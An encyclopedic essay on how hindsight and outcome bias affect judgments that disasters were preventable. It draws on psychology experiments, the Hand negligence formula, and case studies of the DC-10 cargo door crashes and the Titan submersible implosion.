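# Hindsight bias in judging that disasters were preventable with known precautions

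## What it means to call a disaster preventable

The main finding of a disaster inquiry is often that the risk was known and the precaution was not taken. This is sometimes true, but the people who write the finding know the outcome, which the people they judge did not know at the time. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how such knowledge affects judgment. They have found that people judge an event more likely, inevitable or foreseeable once they know that it happened, an effect called hindsight bias. Anyone judging whether a disaster was preventable has to reconstruct what people knew and could have done beforehand, and knowing the outcome can bias that reconstruction.

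The inquiry's sentence contains at least six claims, any of which can be false while others are true:

1. Someone understood the hazard before the event.
2. A warning of it reached a person who was able to act.
3. That warning stood out from the other warnings the person was getting.
4. A remedy existed.
5. The remedy would have worked.
6. The remedy was worth its cost, on the information of the time.

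*Hindsight*, by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1974), describes a small case that can be used to test what "preventable" means. In the spring of 1974, the Oregon State Penitentiary released Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer serving a life sentence, on an overnight "social pass". The state legislature had created the passes to keep convicts in touch with the outside world and make it easier for them to rejoin it. Bowles had been a model prisoner until then, but he promptly fled. A local newspaper called the release an error in screening and wrote that his record, "as we read it now, shows that he could not be trusted". The governor told the warden, Cupp, that he would have to resign if Bowles committed violence while at large. Bowles went on to kidnap an Oregon couple and probably murdered them.

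Several of the claims are obviously true here. Everybody knows that a prisoner on leave may not come back. A remedy existed, since the warden could have refused the pass, and it would have worked. The open questions are whether Bowles's record stood out as a warning and whether refusing him was worth the harm to the leave program. The record held a murder conviction and also a stretch of good behavior. Fischhoff points out that the good behavior came to mean something different after Bowles failed to return the next morning than it would have if he had returned. Refusing everyone with a record like that would more or less end a program that the legislature wanted. Whether that is justified depends on how many such prisoners come back on time, which can't be learned from Bowles's file.

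### Adoption failures and knowledge gaps

A known precaution is a measure that was available before a disaster and that people at the time understood to reduce the hazard. An adoption failure is a disaster that a known precaution would have prevented if people had used it. A knowledge gap is a disaster that happened because people did not yet understand the hazard or its remedy, even if the remedy was physically available. Surgeons, for example, had soap long before they understood that washing their hands between patients would reduce infections.

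The other three claims (that the warning arrived, that it stood out, and that the remedy was worth its cost) bear instead on whether anyone was at fault. Bowles's escape was an adoption failure in the sense just given, but it may still have been a reasonable risk that went wrong. Much of the trouble with the inquiry's sentence is that it literally reports an adoption failure, which is a statement about causes, but nearly everyone who reads it takes it as a charge of neglect.

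In some disasters, people skipped a precaution that would not have helped. The omission may have been careless, but it does not prove that the disaster was preventable.

A single disaster can be both a knowledge gap and an adoption failure, depending on the precaution, so nobody can say whether it was preventable without naming one. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) opens with the Italian city of L'Aquila. On March 31, 2009, after a run of tremors nearby, six scientists and a former government official met there and concluded that nobody could predict a major earthquake. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 300 people. In October 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in jail for manslaughter and ordered them to pay 7.8 million euros in damages. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014. Bernstein and colleagues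 think the trial court probably credited the group with more knowledge than it had. That seems right if the missing precaution is a forecast of the day, in which case the deaths resulted from a knowledge gap. If the missing precaution is stronger buildings in a region with a long history of earthquakes, the deaths look much more like an adoption failure, though not one that a panel meeting six days before could have fixed. The prosecution's complaint was that the experts had falsely reassured residents, a charge that doesn't depend on anyone being able to predict an earthquake.

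### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

*Hindsight Bias*, a review by Roese and Vohs (2012), gives a medical example. A physician fails to detect a tumor on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A later X-ray shows the tumor unmistakably. In court, a second physician who has seen the later X-ray testifies that the first physician should have found the tumor on the earlier one. This is ordinary hindsight bias, and it can occur even when the second physician is being honest.

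Psychologists now divide the bias into three components. The first is distorted memory of one's own earlier estimate ("I said it would happen"). For *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people on the eve of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the participants tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had occurred, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

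The second component is an impression of inevitability ("it had to happen"), which concerns the world, and the third is an impression of foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), which concerns the person judging. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, Groß and Bayen (2021) had 91 people listen to short everyday stories that ended well or badly and respond to the same statements before and after hearing the ending. The inevitability statement was "Under the given circumstances the outcome of the situation is essentially determined", and the foreseeability statement was "I know how the situation will turn out", which the researchers put into the past tense for the second round.

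Roese and Vohs arrange the components of hindsight bias in a hierarchy, with foreseeability at the top and incorporating the others, but they concede that the evidence for this arrangement is sparse. Groß and Bayen treat the components as independent, able to occur singly or together. In support, they cite an experiment in which people who had made a fictitious loss on a risky stock rated the loss as *less* foreseeable afterwards than before, and another in which people who had missed an attractive deal came to see the miss as more inevitable. One explanation is that both shifts protect people from regret, though most of this work uses hypothetical scenarios and Groß and Bayen call the results mixed. If something similar happens after real accidents, inquiries will face opposite biases, because outsiders will tend to find the accident foreseeable while those who were in charge may sincerely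 remember it as unforeseeable.

People who say that a disaster was preventable may also see it as inevitable, in the sense that it was bound to happen once nobody took the precaution. Inevitability alone doesn't show that anyone was to blame. Fischhoff gives the example of a philosophical determinist, who holds that whatever happens has to happen. Such a person might insist that Bowles was bound to escape and deny that anyone could have foreseen it. Fischhoff uses the term "creeping determinism" for the tendency to see reported events as having been more or less bound to happen, without holding any theory on the matter.

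Outcome bias is the separate error of rating the same decision, made on the same information, as worse because it turned out badly. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told 20 students about a physician who decided to perform a bypass operation on a man of 55. The operation would relieve the man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. They were told the 8% risk in both cases, so a revised view of the risk is unlikely to explain the drop. The sample was very small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people recruited online, reports the same effect.

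The example works only because the students knew everything relevant that the physician knew. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that when people judging a decision lack some of that information, a bad result may be a fair clue to what the decision maker saw or overlooked.

Bernstein and colleagues list outcome bias among the "many aliases" of hindsight bias, because in every variant people struggle to ignore something they know. But the distinction is useful for judging disasters. Hindsight bias makes people misjudge the facts of the time, so that the hazard seems better understood than it was, the warning clearer, and the probability higher. Correcting the record will help with this, but it may do nothing about outcome bias, which can lead people to condemn a decision even when they have all those facts right.

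### What a precaution has to be worth

For the last of the six claims, that the remedy was worth its cost, American law has a formula. Judge Learned Hand stated it in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Under the Hand formula a person owes a precaution when its cost is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the harm:

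B < P × L

Here B (for "burden") is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. Suppose that a guard on a machine costs $50,000, that the accident it prevents would cost $10 million, and that the chance of the accident over the guard's life is 0.4%. Then P × L = 0.004 × $10,000,000 = $40,000, which is less than $50,000, so under this test the owner has no duty to install the guard. If the guard would stop only half of such accidents, the figure to compare with its cost falls to $20,000. Anyone who claims that a remedy was worth its cost is therefore also assuming something about how well it would have worked.

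Now suppose the accident happens, and someone who knows about it estimates P at 0.8%. The product is then $80,000, and the owner looks negligent. Doubling P is a plausible error, since in the experiments in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinting a 1975 paper), learning that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. In the extreme case, the judge reasons that the accident did happen and in effect sets P to 1. Under the formula, the owner is then negligent for omitting any precaution that costs less than the damage.

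The guard would have saved $10 million for $50,000, but the owner had to decide whether to buy it without knowing which accident was coming. If a plant has 250 such machines, each with a 0.4% chance of an accident, on average one will have an accident. Guards for all of them cost $12.5 million, which is more than the $10 million they can be expected to save. Whichever machine fails, an inquiry can truthfully report that a $50,000 guard would have prevented the loss, but an owner who had put guards on every machine would have wasted money. P therefore has to be the probability before the event. Similarly, L has to be the harm one could expect beforehand, because the accident that occurred may have been unusually bad.

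Many countries have the same standard in law, at least formally. Roese and Vohs note that courts may judge a defendant only on what he or she could reasonably have known at the time of acting. They consider knowledge gained afterwards useful for present and future decisions, but a source of error when people apply it to a past moment. After the accident, the owner may well raise the estimate for next year and buy the guard then.

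For rare events, P in the formula may be only a guess, a weakness that no legal rule removes. Fischhoff asks who could refute a person who puts the chance of thermonuclear war during the 1960s at 1%, or at 98.6%. Because no such war occurred, the only estimate we know to be wrong is 100%. If nobody wrote down a probability beforehand, a judge who supplies one later has very little to check it against.

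### Where the idea came from

Research on hindsight bias began with an annoyance in clinical psychology. In *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences*, Paul Meehl (1973) attacked the meetings at which hospital staff discuss a psychiatric patient. One of his complaints was that his colleagues forgot that a moderately strong symptom tells one little when the illness is very rare, which is equally true of warnings of disaster. He had also noticed that clinicians, once they learned how a case had turned out, claimed to have known it all along. According to Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*, Meehl had no name for this and was merely annoyed by it.

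Fischhoff came across the essay as a graduate student, in a seminar at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. He saw the same thing in the way people talk about politics, and it became the topic of his dissertation. In *Hindsight bias*, a short introduction to his papers on the subject, he names a second influence, Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which described how the signals of the attack were hidden by noise. Meehl and Wohlstetter had already observed the bias. Fischhoff says he added experimental tasks that could show it clearly and distinguish it from genuine learning from the outcome.

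Fischhoff thought the distinction mattered for practice as well as for fairness. If Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander at Pearl Harbor, saw or could have seen the attack coming and failed to act, he was negligent and the Navy should find better officers. If the attack looks imminent only in retrospect, better officers won't help, and the money should go into reducing surprises or preparing for them. The same distinction applies to Warden Cupp's case. His critics' lesson was, in Fischhoff's summary, "don't issue passes to prisoners you can see are going to escape". No warden can use that advice, because a prisoner's behavior on leave is hard to predict. A warden who accepts this can end the passes, use statistics to pick out the riskier prisoners, or tell the public about the program's risks and purpose.

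## The view that known hazards were ignored

Warden Cupp's critics found their warning in a file that had looked harmless the day before. Several writers on industrial and organizational disasters believe that before most large accidents, by contrast, the danger was already on record, often in the organization's own papers, and that people who could have acted on it did nothing or too little. These writers disagree a good deal about how aware those people were.

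The British sociologist Barry Turner gave the view its first systematic form in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), which compared the public inquiries into three British disasters: the colliery tip that slid onto a school at Aberfan, a collision on a level crossing at Hixon, and the fire at the Summerland leisure center. He found that they shared features including rigid beliefs within institutions, neglected complaints from outsiders, breaches of regulations and a tendency to play down danger as it emerged. He also described "decoys", problems that distracted people from the hazard that eventually caused the disaster. These features build up during what Turner called the incubation stage, which ends when an event sets off the disaster and people have to revise their beliefs.

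In Turner's account, warning signs accumulate unnoticed because the organization's beliefs keep anyone from putting the available information together. He was not accusing managers of knowingly ignoring a danger. He also observed that an inquiry turns a problem that was ill-structured before the disaster into a well-structured one. That comes close to describing hindsight bias, although Turner regarded it as part of how institutions learn.

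Trevor Kletz, a former safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, put more weight on forgetting. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, quotes him on its *Safety and Loss Prevention* page as saying, "Organisations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on". Kletz described a pattern in which a company learns from an accident how to prevent another, the people who learned it take other jobs, and the company has a similar accident a decade or so later. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, quotes his view that accidents happen "because we do not use available knowledge". But knowledge available to a company may be unknown to its current engineers. An engineer who has never heard of a retired colleague's accident report isn't ignoring it, even if the company had every chance to preserve the lesson.

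Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, is more willing to say who should have learned. He was an expert witness at the Royal Commission on the 1998 explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant, which killed two men and cut gas supplies to the state of Victoria for almost two weeks. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Lessons from Longford*, he traced the accident to a deficient safety culture among managers. In *Failure to learn*, Hopkins (2008) compared Longford with the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured more than 170 other people. Human Factors 101's *People can forget to be afraid* (2023) explains that he chose the title because there had been so many warnings from the rest of the industry, from other BP sites and from within the refinery. The warnings from within the refinery are stronger evidence of neglect than those from other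 companies, because a refinery manager can hardly claim not to have heard of an incident at the same site but may never have heard of an explosion at another company's plant in Australia.

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who write on management, offer the most explicit criteria. They call a disaster a "predictable surprise" when it catches leaders off guard even though they had all the information they needed to expect it. Their 2004 book of that name lists six signs. Leaders know that a problem exists and will not solve itself. Members of the organization can see it getting worse. Fixing it costs a lot now, and the benefits come later. That cost is certain, while the benefit is avoiding a loss that is uncertain but probably larger. People prefer to leave things as they are. Finally, a small, vocal minority profits from inaction and works to prolong it.

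Only the first two marks concern whether anyone knew of the danger. The others explain why people don't act, and most of them also fit cases in which not acting was sensible. The plant owner who rightly declines to put a $50,000 guard on every machine is also avoiding a cost that is certain and immediate, and leaving things as they are. Bazerman and Watkins accept that leaders cannot always be blamed for lack of foresight. West, in *Best In Brief*, summarizes their remedy as recognizing a threat, giving it priority and mobilizing people to deal with it. A leader can fail at any of these stages. In the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman asks of such failures, "did I notice or did I notice and not act?", and he thinks the answer often lies somewhere in between. His examples are US airline security before September 11, 2001 and the New Orleans levees before Hurricane Katrina.

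### When the same accident has happened before

The best argument for this view is that some disasters repeat earlier ones. If an earlier accident showed that something can happen, and how, people who know about that accident don't need hindsight to see the danger of another. A judge can ignore the second accident and still conclude from the first that people understood the hazard. Often the judge can also conclude that a remedy existed, because the first investigation proposed one.

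The argument is much less useful for judging how likely the second accident was. Between 1958 and 1987 the London Underground averaged 20 escalator fires a year, which staff called "smoulderings". Some caused damage and passengers breathed in smoke, but nobody died, and managers did not carry out the recommendations made after earlier fires. In November 1987 a fire that began under an escalator at King's Cross station killed 31 people. The hazard was very well known, but the earlier fires had led staff to think it was mild.

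They were wrong to draw that lesson even from the figures they had. Twenty fires a year for 29 years makes 580 fires without a death. If each fire independently had a 0.5% chance of killing someone, the chance of no deaths in 580 fires would still be about 5% (0.995^580). At 20 fires a year, that risk means roughly a one in ten chance of a fatal fire each year. So the record could not rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable, although it didn't prove that the risk was that high.

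Whether a disaster repeated a known hazard also depends on what counts as the same accident. In February 1989 the forward cargo door of a United Airlines Boeing 747 opened at about 22,000 feet near Honolulu. The accident could be called a repetition, since cargo doors had come off airliners before. But according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-122*, the investigators concluded that the ground crew had probably closed the door normally and that an electrical fault had then driven the latches toward the open position. A better lock against careless closing would not have helped. A month later a DC-9 freighter crashed, killing two people, after an improperly latched cargo door opened in flight. In that case the investigators blamed the regulator, among others, which knew of earlier door openings on the type and had not required a change to the warning system.

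The argument from repetition should therefore be accepted only if the two accidents share a mechanism and a remedy proposed after the first could have prevented the second. Otherwise, someone who knows about the second accident can always find a description vague enough to fit both.

### The DC-10 cargo door

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 was a wide-body airliner with a cargo hold under the rear of the passenger cabin. Latches held the cargo door shut, and pins slid in behind the latches to lock them. The outside handle moved the pins and closed a small vent door. The designers intended the handle to fold away only if the pins were in place, and an open vent to keep the aircraft from pressurizing.

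On June 12, 1972, a ramp agent in Detroit had trouble with the rear cargo door of American Airlines Flight 96. He forced the handle down with his knee, and the vent door did not close properly. The aircraft took off with 56 passengers and 11 crew. At about 11,750 feet, near Windsor, Ontario, the door came off. The hold lost its pressure at once, and the cabin air above pushed part of the floor down into it. The cables to the tail and the rear engine ran through the floor beams, so the pilots lost the rudder and much of their elevator control. They landed at Detroit with eleven people slightly hurt.

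The US National Transportation Safety Board published its full findings in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor* (1973), but it had not waited for them. In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972), a letter issued on July 6, 1972, the board told the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft, that a force of about 120 pounds on the handle could close the vent door and stow the handle with the pins not engaged. The same force bent the mechanism enough to give the pilots a false signal that the door was safe. The board asked for two changes:

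- a lock that made it physically impossible to put the handle and vent door in their closed positions unless the pins were fully engaged;
- relief vents between the cabin and the hold, so that a sudden loss of pressure below would not break the floor.

The FAA's head, John Shaffer, replied the next day. He wrote that operators were checking the doors every 100 hours and would make the manufacturer's modifications within 300 hours. More changes to the lock were under study, but complete venting might not be feasible.

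Another warning came from Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, the subcontractor that built the DC-10's fuselage and doors. On June 27, 1972, fifteen days after Windsor, he wrote to his supervisor that it seemed inevitable that cargo doors would come open during the next 20 years. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* quotes him as writing, "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane". He added that ground tests, which dated from 1970, had already shown this weakness.

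Normally the FAA would have issued an airworthiness directive, a public order with the force of law. Its regional office had begun to prepare one, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*. Shaffer instead made a "gentleman's agreement" with McDonnell Douglas that the company would fix the door through service bulletins to the aircraft's owners. The encyclopedia entry *DC-10 Case* attributes the agreement to the FAA's double duty to ensure safety and promote the industry, since a public order would have helped Lockheed, which was selling a rival aircraft.

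On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 took off from Orly airport in Paris. Its rear cargo door came off between 11,000 and 12,000 feet, the floor collapsed, and the aircraft crashed in the Ermenonville forest, killing all 346 people on board. The French commission of inquiry, whose report appeared in English as *8/1976 Turkish Airlines DC-10, TC-JAV, 3 March 1974* (1976), found that the aircraft lacked a support plate that the manufacturer had designed to stop people from forcing the door handle. Someone had started the modification and roughly filed down the lock tube, but had not finished the work. The lock pins were also out of adjustment, so the handle went down without unusual force. According to the FAA, the manufacturer's paperwork showed the plate as installed.

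Documents from 1972 are enough to show that people understood the hazard and that a warning reached someone who could act. The NTSB described the mechanism and the consequence in a letter to the regulator, who replied. Applegate's memorandum is quoted far more often, but it is weaker evidence that a warning reached someone who could act. Convair's managers chose not to pass it on, and it came to light only through lawyers after the crash. It shows that a senior engineer foresaw the loss of an aircraft, but McDonnell Douglas and the FAA never saw it and so could not have ignored it.

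How far the warning stood out is less certain. An officially investigated accident stands out more than one rumor among hundreds, and the NTSB's letter was short and specific. On the other hand, everyone on Flight 96 had survived. The BEA, the French investigation bureau, points out in its history of the crash that the floor was lightly loaded at Windsor and heavily loaded at Paris. Someone in 1972 might have taken the safe landing as proof that a DC-10 could lose a door and still land safely, although the NTSB had explained why nobody should rely on that.

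Whether a remedy existed and would have worked depends on the remedy. For the support plate, the answer was partly learned after the crash. At Windsor a man had to force the handle, but on the Paris aircraft the pins were so badly set that nobody had to, and investigators learned this only from the wreckage. The BEA's *Accident to the McDonnell Douglas DC10 registered TC-JAV operated by Turkish Airlines* calls the modifications insufficient as well as incomplete. A view port for checking the pins also offered little protection. The Paris aircraft had one, but nobody at Orly looked through it, and its small diameter would have made the pins hard to see. The NTSB's two proposals were stronger. A handle that could not close over unengaged pins would have kept the aircraft on the ground, and adequate vents would have protected the floor whatever had made the door open. Because the FAA had doubts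 about venting, the second remedy was still only a proposal in 1972. The agency did order changes to the floors and venting of wide-body airliners in 1975, which suggests that the obstacle was never purely technical.

Nobody seems to have decided that the plate was too expensive. The manufacturer had designed it, told operators to fit it and recorded it as fitted. It was missing because of bad workmanship, and a legally binding order might not have caught the omission, because an inspector who trusted the paperwork would have signed the aircraft off. The dispute over money was about the larger changes that Applegate wanted to the door and the floor. Those would have meant grounding the aircraft, and Convair and McDonnell Douglas could not agree on who should pay. Still, a manager who accepted Applegate's forecast had to expect the loss of at least one airliner with perhaps 300 people on board,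 and it is hard to imagine that repairing a fleet that was still small would have cost more.

After the Paris crash, the FAA's *AD 74-08-04* (1975), in its amended form, required every operator to install the inspection ports and check the doors before the next flight, following a service bulletin dated June 19, 1972. The French commission wrote in its findings, reprinted in *Conclusions TC-JAV* (2008), that all the risks had become evident at Windsor, "but no efficacious corrective action had followed". This is a fair reading of the pre-crash documents on the lock and the floor, but it does not extend to the missing plate on that aircraft, which nobody in authority appears to have known about.

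### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, built the Titan to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 meters down. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, designed the vessel around a carbon-fiber cylinder with titanium ends. Most deep-diving craft that carry people have hulls of steel or titanium, and engineers know well how those metals behave under repeated pressure. No submersible of this design had been lost before, so the argument from repetition does not apply.

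The written warnings began in January 2018, when David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, gave the company an inspection report that listed safety problems. The company fired him. In a court filing later that year, he said that samples of the carbon fiber had visible flaws, that repeated dives could enlarge such flaws, and that the company had refused to scan the hull for them. He also said that the viewport's maker had certified it only to 1,300 meters.

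In March 2018 Will Kohnen, who chaired the Marine Technology Society's committee on crewed submersibles, drafted a letter to Rush that more than 30 people from the field signed. They warned that OceanGate's experimental approach could have consequences ranging from minor to catastrophic, and they urged the company to have the vessel certified by a classification society, an outside body that reviews a vessel's design and oversees its construction and testing. The Marine Technology Society never formally sent the letter, but Rush saw it and discussed it with Kohnen. The same month Rush told Rob McCallum, an expedition organizer who was urging him by email to get the vessel certified, that he was tired of people in the industry using safety arguments to stop innovation. In 2019 OceanGate published an essay explaining why it would not seek certification. The company argued that most accidents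 at sea come from operator error, which certification does not prevent, and that bringing outsiders up to date on each new idea would slow development.

On June 18, 2023, the Titan imploded on its way to the wreck, killing Rush and four others. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation issued its report in August 2025. Its chair, Jason Neubauer, said, "This marine casualty and the loss of five lives was preventable." According to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*, the board named OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the primary factors. WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company's CEO* also reports the finding that Rush ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations. The board also criticized the federal government's slow handling of Lochridge's 2018 whistleblower complaint, which it considered a missed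 chance to step in.

The hull that Lochridge inspected in 2018 was not the one that imploded, which complicates the story of the ignored warning. OceanGate found a crack in the first hull in 2019, after a number of test dives, and replaced it. Lochridge's warning about the original material turned out to be well founded. The second hull made about a dozen successful trips to the *Titanic* in 2021 and 2022, and someone inclined to trust the design would have seen those trips as an answer to the critics.

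The most direct warning about the second hull came in July 2022, when people on board heard a loud bang as the Titan surfaced. The company put the noise down to the hull shifting in its frame. Sensors on the hull had recorded a change in how it responded to pressure, and investigators later read the data as a sign of damage to the carbon fiber. The Coast Guard board thought OceanGate should have analyzed the data and acted on it. Instead, the company stored the vessel outdoors over the winter and took passengers down again the next year. The confident interpretation of the data came only after the loss. The charge against OceanGate is still strong, because the company had presented the sensors as its main protection against a failing hull and so should have investigated the change even before it knew what the change meant.

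The documents from 2018 show that experts understood the general hazard, a new kind of hull that might weaken with use, and that Rush heard about it from several sources. They contain no prediction of where or when the hull would fail. The warning was also very prominent, since it came from a large part of a small profession and from the company's own director of operations. Rush could point to the excellent safety record of other submersibles, but those with the best record were largely the certified ones.

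Certification was available as a remedy, but no classification society had a ready-made standard for a carbon-fiber hull at that depth, so OceanGate would have faced a long program of tests. Neubauer himself, in a fuller statement given in World Ports' *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely "Preventable"* (2025), called for clearer options for operators whose ideas fall outside the existing rules. That certification would have prevented the disaster is an inference, though a safe one. Either the tests would have led to a sound hull, or the society would have refused its certificate and, if OceanGate had respected the refusal, no passengers would have gone. The second outcome, like refusing every prisoner a pass, prevents the harm by giving up the activity.

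The 2018 documents contain no figures for the cost of certification. Suppose that testing and delay would have cost $10 million, and value each of the five lives at $10 million. By the Hand formula, certification was then worth the money if it removed more than a 20% chance of losing the vessel during its working life. Over 50 dives, that comes to a risk of about 1 in 220 per dive. The letter's signers may well have thought the danger was greater than that, but they did not put a number on it in these documents. Even without hindsight, we can say that Rush had no test results to justify assuming a lower risk, and that he had turned down the usual means of getting them.

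### Whether the cases prove too much

A skeptic will reply that choosing the right disasters can make this view look convincing. The DC-10 and the Titan are famous partly because written records show so clearly that warnings were dismissed. Turner worked from public inquiries, and Kletz and Hopkins from accidents, so all three began with organizations in which something had gone wrong. A company that dismissed a letter like Kohnen's and never had an accident would not have come to their attention. We can't learn how well a dismissed warning predicts an accident without including such companies in the comparison.

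This objection holds against any claim about frequency. Two cases cannot show that most disasters are adoption failures, that Kletz was right about accidents in general, or how often an engineer who writes a memorandum like Applegate's turns out to be mistaken. The objection does not refute the narrower claim that known hazards are sometimes really neglected, since one sound case is enough to establish that. The NTSB's letter is dated July 6, 1972, regardless of why later readers looked for it.

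Evidence is also selected within a case. Lawyers searching the files of a company they are suing will pick out the one memorandum that predicted the crash, and readers don't know how many others predicted accidents that never happened. Applegate's forecast is open to this doubt, especially because he had a commercial reason to write it. He thought McDonnell Douglas was setting his company up to take the blame. The NTSB's recommendations are much less open to it because they were the official response to the DC-10's only in-service accident of that kind at the time, and a historian who knew nothing of the Paris crash would still come across them first.

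The FAA's blame is harder to judge. Shaffer knew about the hazard, but he believed that the manufacturer was dealing with it, and service bulletins are a routine way to correct faults in aircraft. If manufacturers had nearly always finished such informal repairs, trusting this one to do so was an ordinary risk, though an unwise one with a fault that had almost destroyed an aircraft. If they had often failed to finish them, he had good reason to know that a promise was not enough. To settle the question, someone would have to count the other repairs that the FAA left to manufacturers in those years and see how many were never finished.

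## The view that investigations create the ignored warning

Anyone who knows about the Paris crash is likely to call the FAA reckless for relying on a manufacturer's promise. One group of safety researchers distrusts such verdicts, even correct ones, because of how people reach them. Its best-known members are David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people control complex machines; Richard Cook, an anesthesiologist; and Sidney Dekker, a human factors specialist. They argue that an investigator who works backwards from the wreckage will find ignored warnings and missed chances before almost any accident, even one in which everyone was doing routine work with ordinary care. Turner thought that warning signs build up unnoticed before a disaster, but these researchers suspect that investigators create much of that pattern when they look back.

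Their reasoning begins with local rationality, the principle that people's actions made sense to them given their goals, knowledge and attention at the time. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, derive it from Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning. People at work can't look at all the evidence or keep in mind everything they know, and most are pursuing conflicting goals. They act sensibly on the part of the situation they can see. Woods and Cook accept that such an action can still be wrong, but they don't think anyone can understand it by comparing it with what an all-knowing person would have done.

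People often know a fact but fail to recall it when it matters, particularly if they learned it in a different setting. Woods and Cook call this inert knowledge. After an accident, the same people immediately see what the fact meant, and an investigator may take this as proof that they knew of the danger and ignored it.

Woods and Cook support the principle with two old cases. In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant, Kinnebrook, because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Bessel, later found that observers differed widely because the method required them to combine the sound of a pendulum clock with the sight of a star against a line in the telescope, a task that firing Kinnebrook had not made any easier. The other case concerns military air crashes that investigators attributed to pilot error in 1947. Fitts and Jones studied pilots in the cockpit and found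 that they often misread instruments or moved the wrong control, especially when they were busy, because of how designers had laid out the displays and controls. Usually the pilots noticed in time. Someone who studied only the crashes would have missed those harmless errors and concluded that the dead pilots were unusually careless.

### How an account written afterwards changes the events

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, describes how hindsight changes a story, using examples mostly from aviation. In one, American Airlines Flight 965 was approaching Cali, Colombia, almost two hours late on December 20, 1995, when the controller offered the pilots a straight-in landing on runway 19. They accepted. The Boeing 757 later turned left toward the mountains and crashed.

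Investigators begin by arranging events in a sequence. The Colombian investigators attributed the pilots' mistakes to their hurry to land. They cited a remark by the captain at 21:26 about keeping the speed up, and a four-second exchange more than ten minutes later in which the pilots agreed to take the new runway. Dekker objects that the investigators picked such fragments from over half an hour of flying, during which the pilots did and discussed many other things. The pilots had separate reasons for each remark when they made it. Placed together, the remarks make it look as if the pilots were hurrying throughout the flight, from the late departure to the crash into a mountain.

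The example is not entirely fair to the investigators. The first officer said that they would have to "scramble to get down", so the idea of haste came from the crew. But the recording can't show whether haste caused the errors. To judge that, one would need to know how often crews talk like this before landing safely, and investigators seldom have reason to listen to recordings of those flights.

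The account then lists what people could have done. For example, the pilots could have refused the runway change or broken off the approach. Such statements, called counterfactuals, are often true, but Dekker objects that investigators offer them in place of an explanation. Knowing that the pilots could have refused the runway change does not explain why they accepted it. Listing counterfactuals also makes the flight look like a series of choices that the pilots got wrong every time. The pilots may not have felt that they were choosing anything, because they were carrying on with a plan that still seemed to be working.

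The account then combines scattered data into one clear warning. Boeing told the investigators how the crew could have known that the aircraft was turning: a curved path on the map display, if they had selected it, a needle displaced to the right, about 16 degrees of bank, and headings moving to the right. All of this was in the cockpit, but Dekker distinguishes data that were physically available from data that a person could have been expected to notice while doing several other things. He adds, citing the sociologist Diane Vaughan, that a group's culture affects what its members notice. A list like Boeing's leaves out everything else that the pilots were reading, hearing and deciding at the time. Similarly, when an accident involves a whole organization, memoranda from different years and departments end up in one folder that nobody had before the accident.

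Finally, investigators compare people's conduct with a rule. Procedure required the Cali pilots to check entries in the flight computer and get each other's approval, but one of them made an entry without doing so. Dekker replies that people's work nearly always departs from written procedures, including on flights that end well. If crews skipped that check on half of all flights, skipping it would not distinguish this flight from the many that landed safely, although it could still have been one of the causes. Where no written rule fits, investigators can fall back on "good airmanship", which is so vague that they can use it to fault almost any decision that turned out badly.

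These criticisms do not affect every part of a claim that a disaster was preventable. "This would have prevented it" is a counterfactual, and Dekker agrees that counterfactuals can help find safeguards. An effective remedy may well have existed, whatever the pilots were thinking. His argument is mainly about whether the warning stood out and whether "they could have prevented it" implies "they neglected it".

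### Where the search for causes stops

Woods and Cook (1999) write in *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure* that investigators have traditionally looked for the person or group closest to the accident who could have acted differently, called this human error, and ended the investigation. Woods and Cook would treat a finding of human error as the starting point for an investigation. They hold that an accident in a complex system requires several small failures, each necessary but not sufficient alone, and that many of these failures are present long before the accident.

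If that is right, counting missed chances is a poor way to measure neglect. Suppose a plant has five independent defenses, each out of order on one day in ten, and an accident happens only when all five are out at once. All five will be out on one day in 100,000 (0.1⁵), or about once in 270 years. At least one will be out on 41% of days (1 − 0.9⁵), almost always without consequences. After an accident, an inquiry will find five failures and can truthfully report that repairing any one of them would have prevented it. A plant with ten such defenses would be far safer, but an inquiry into an accident there would find ten failures.

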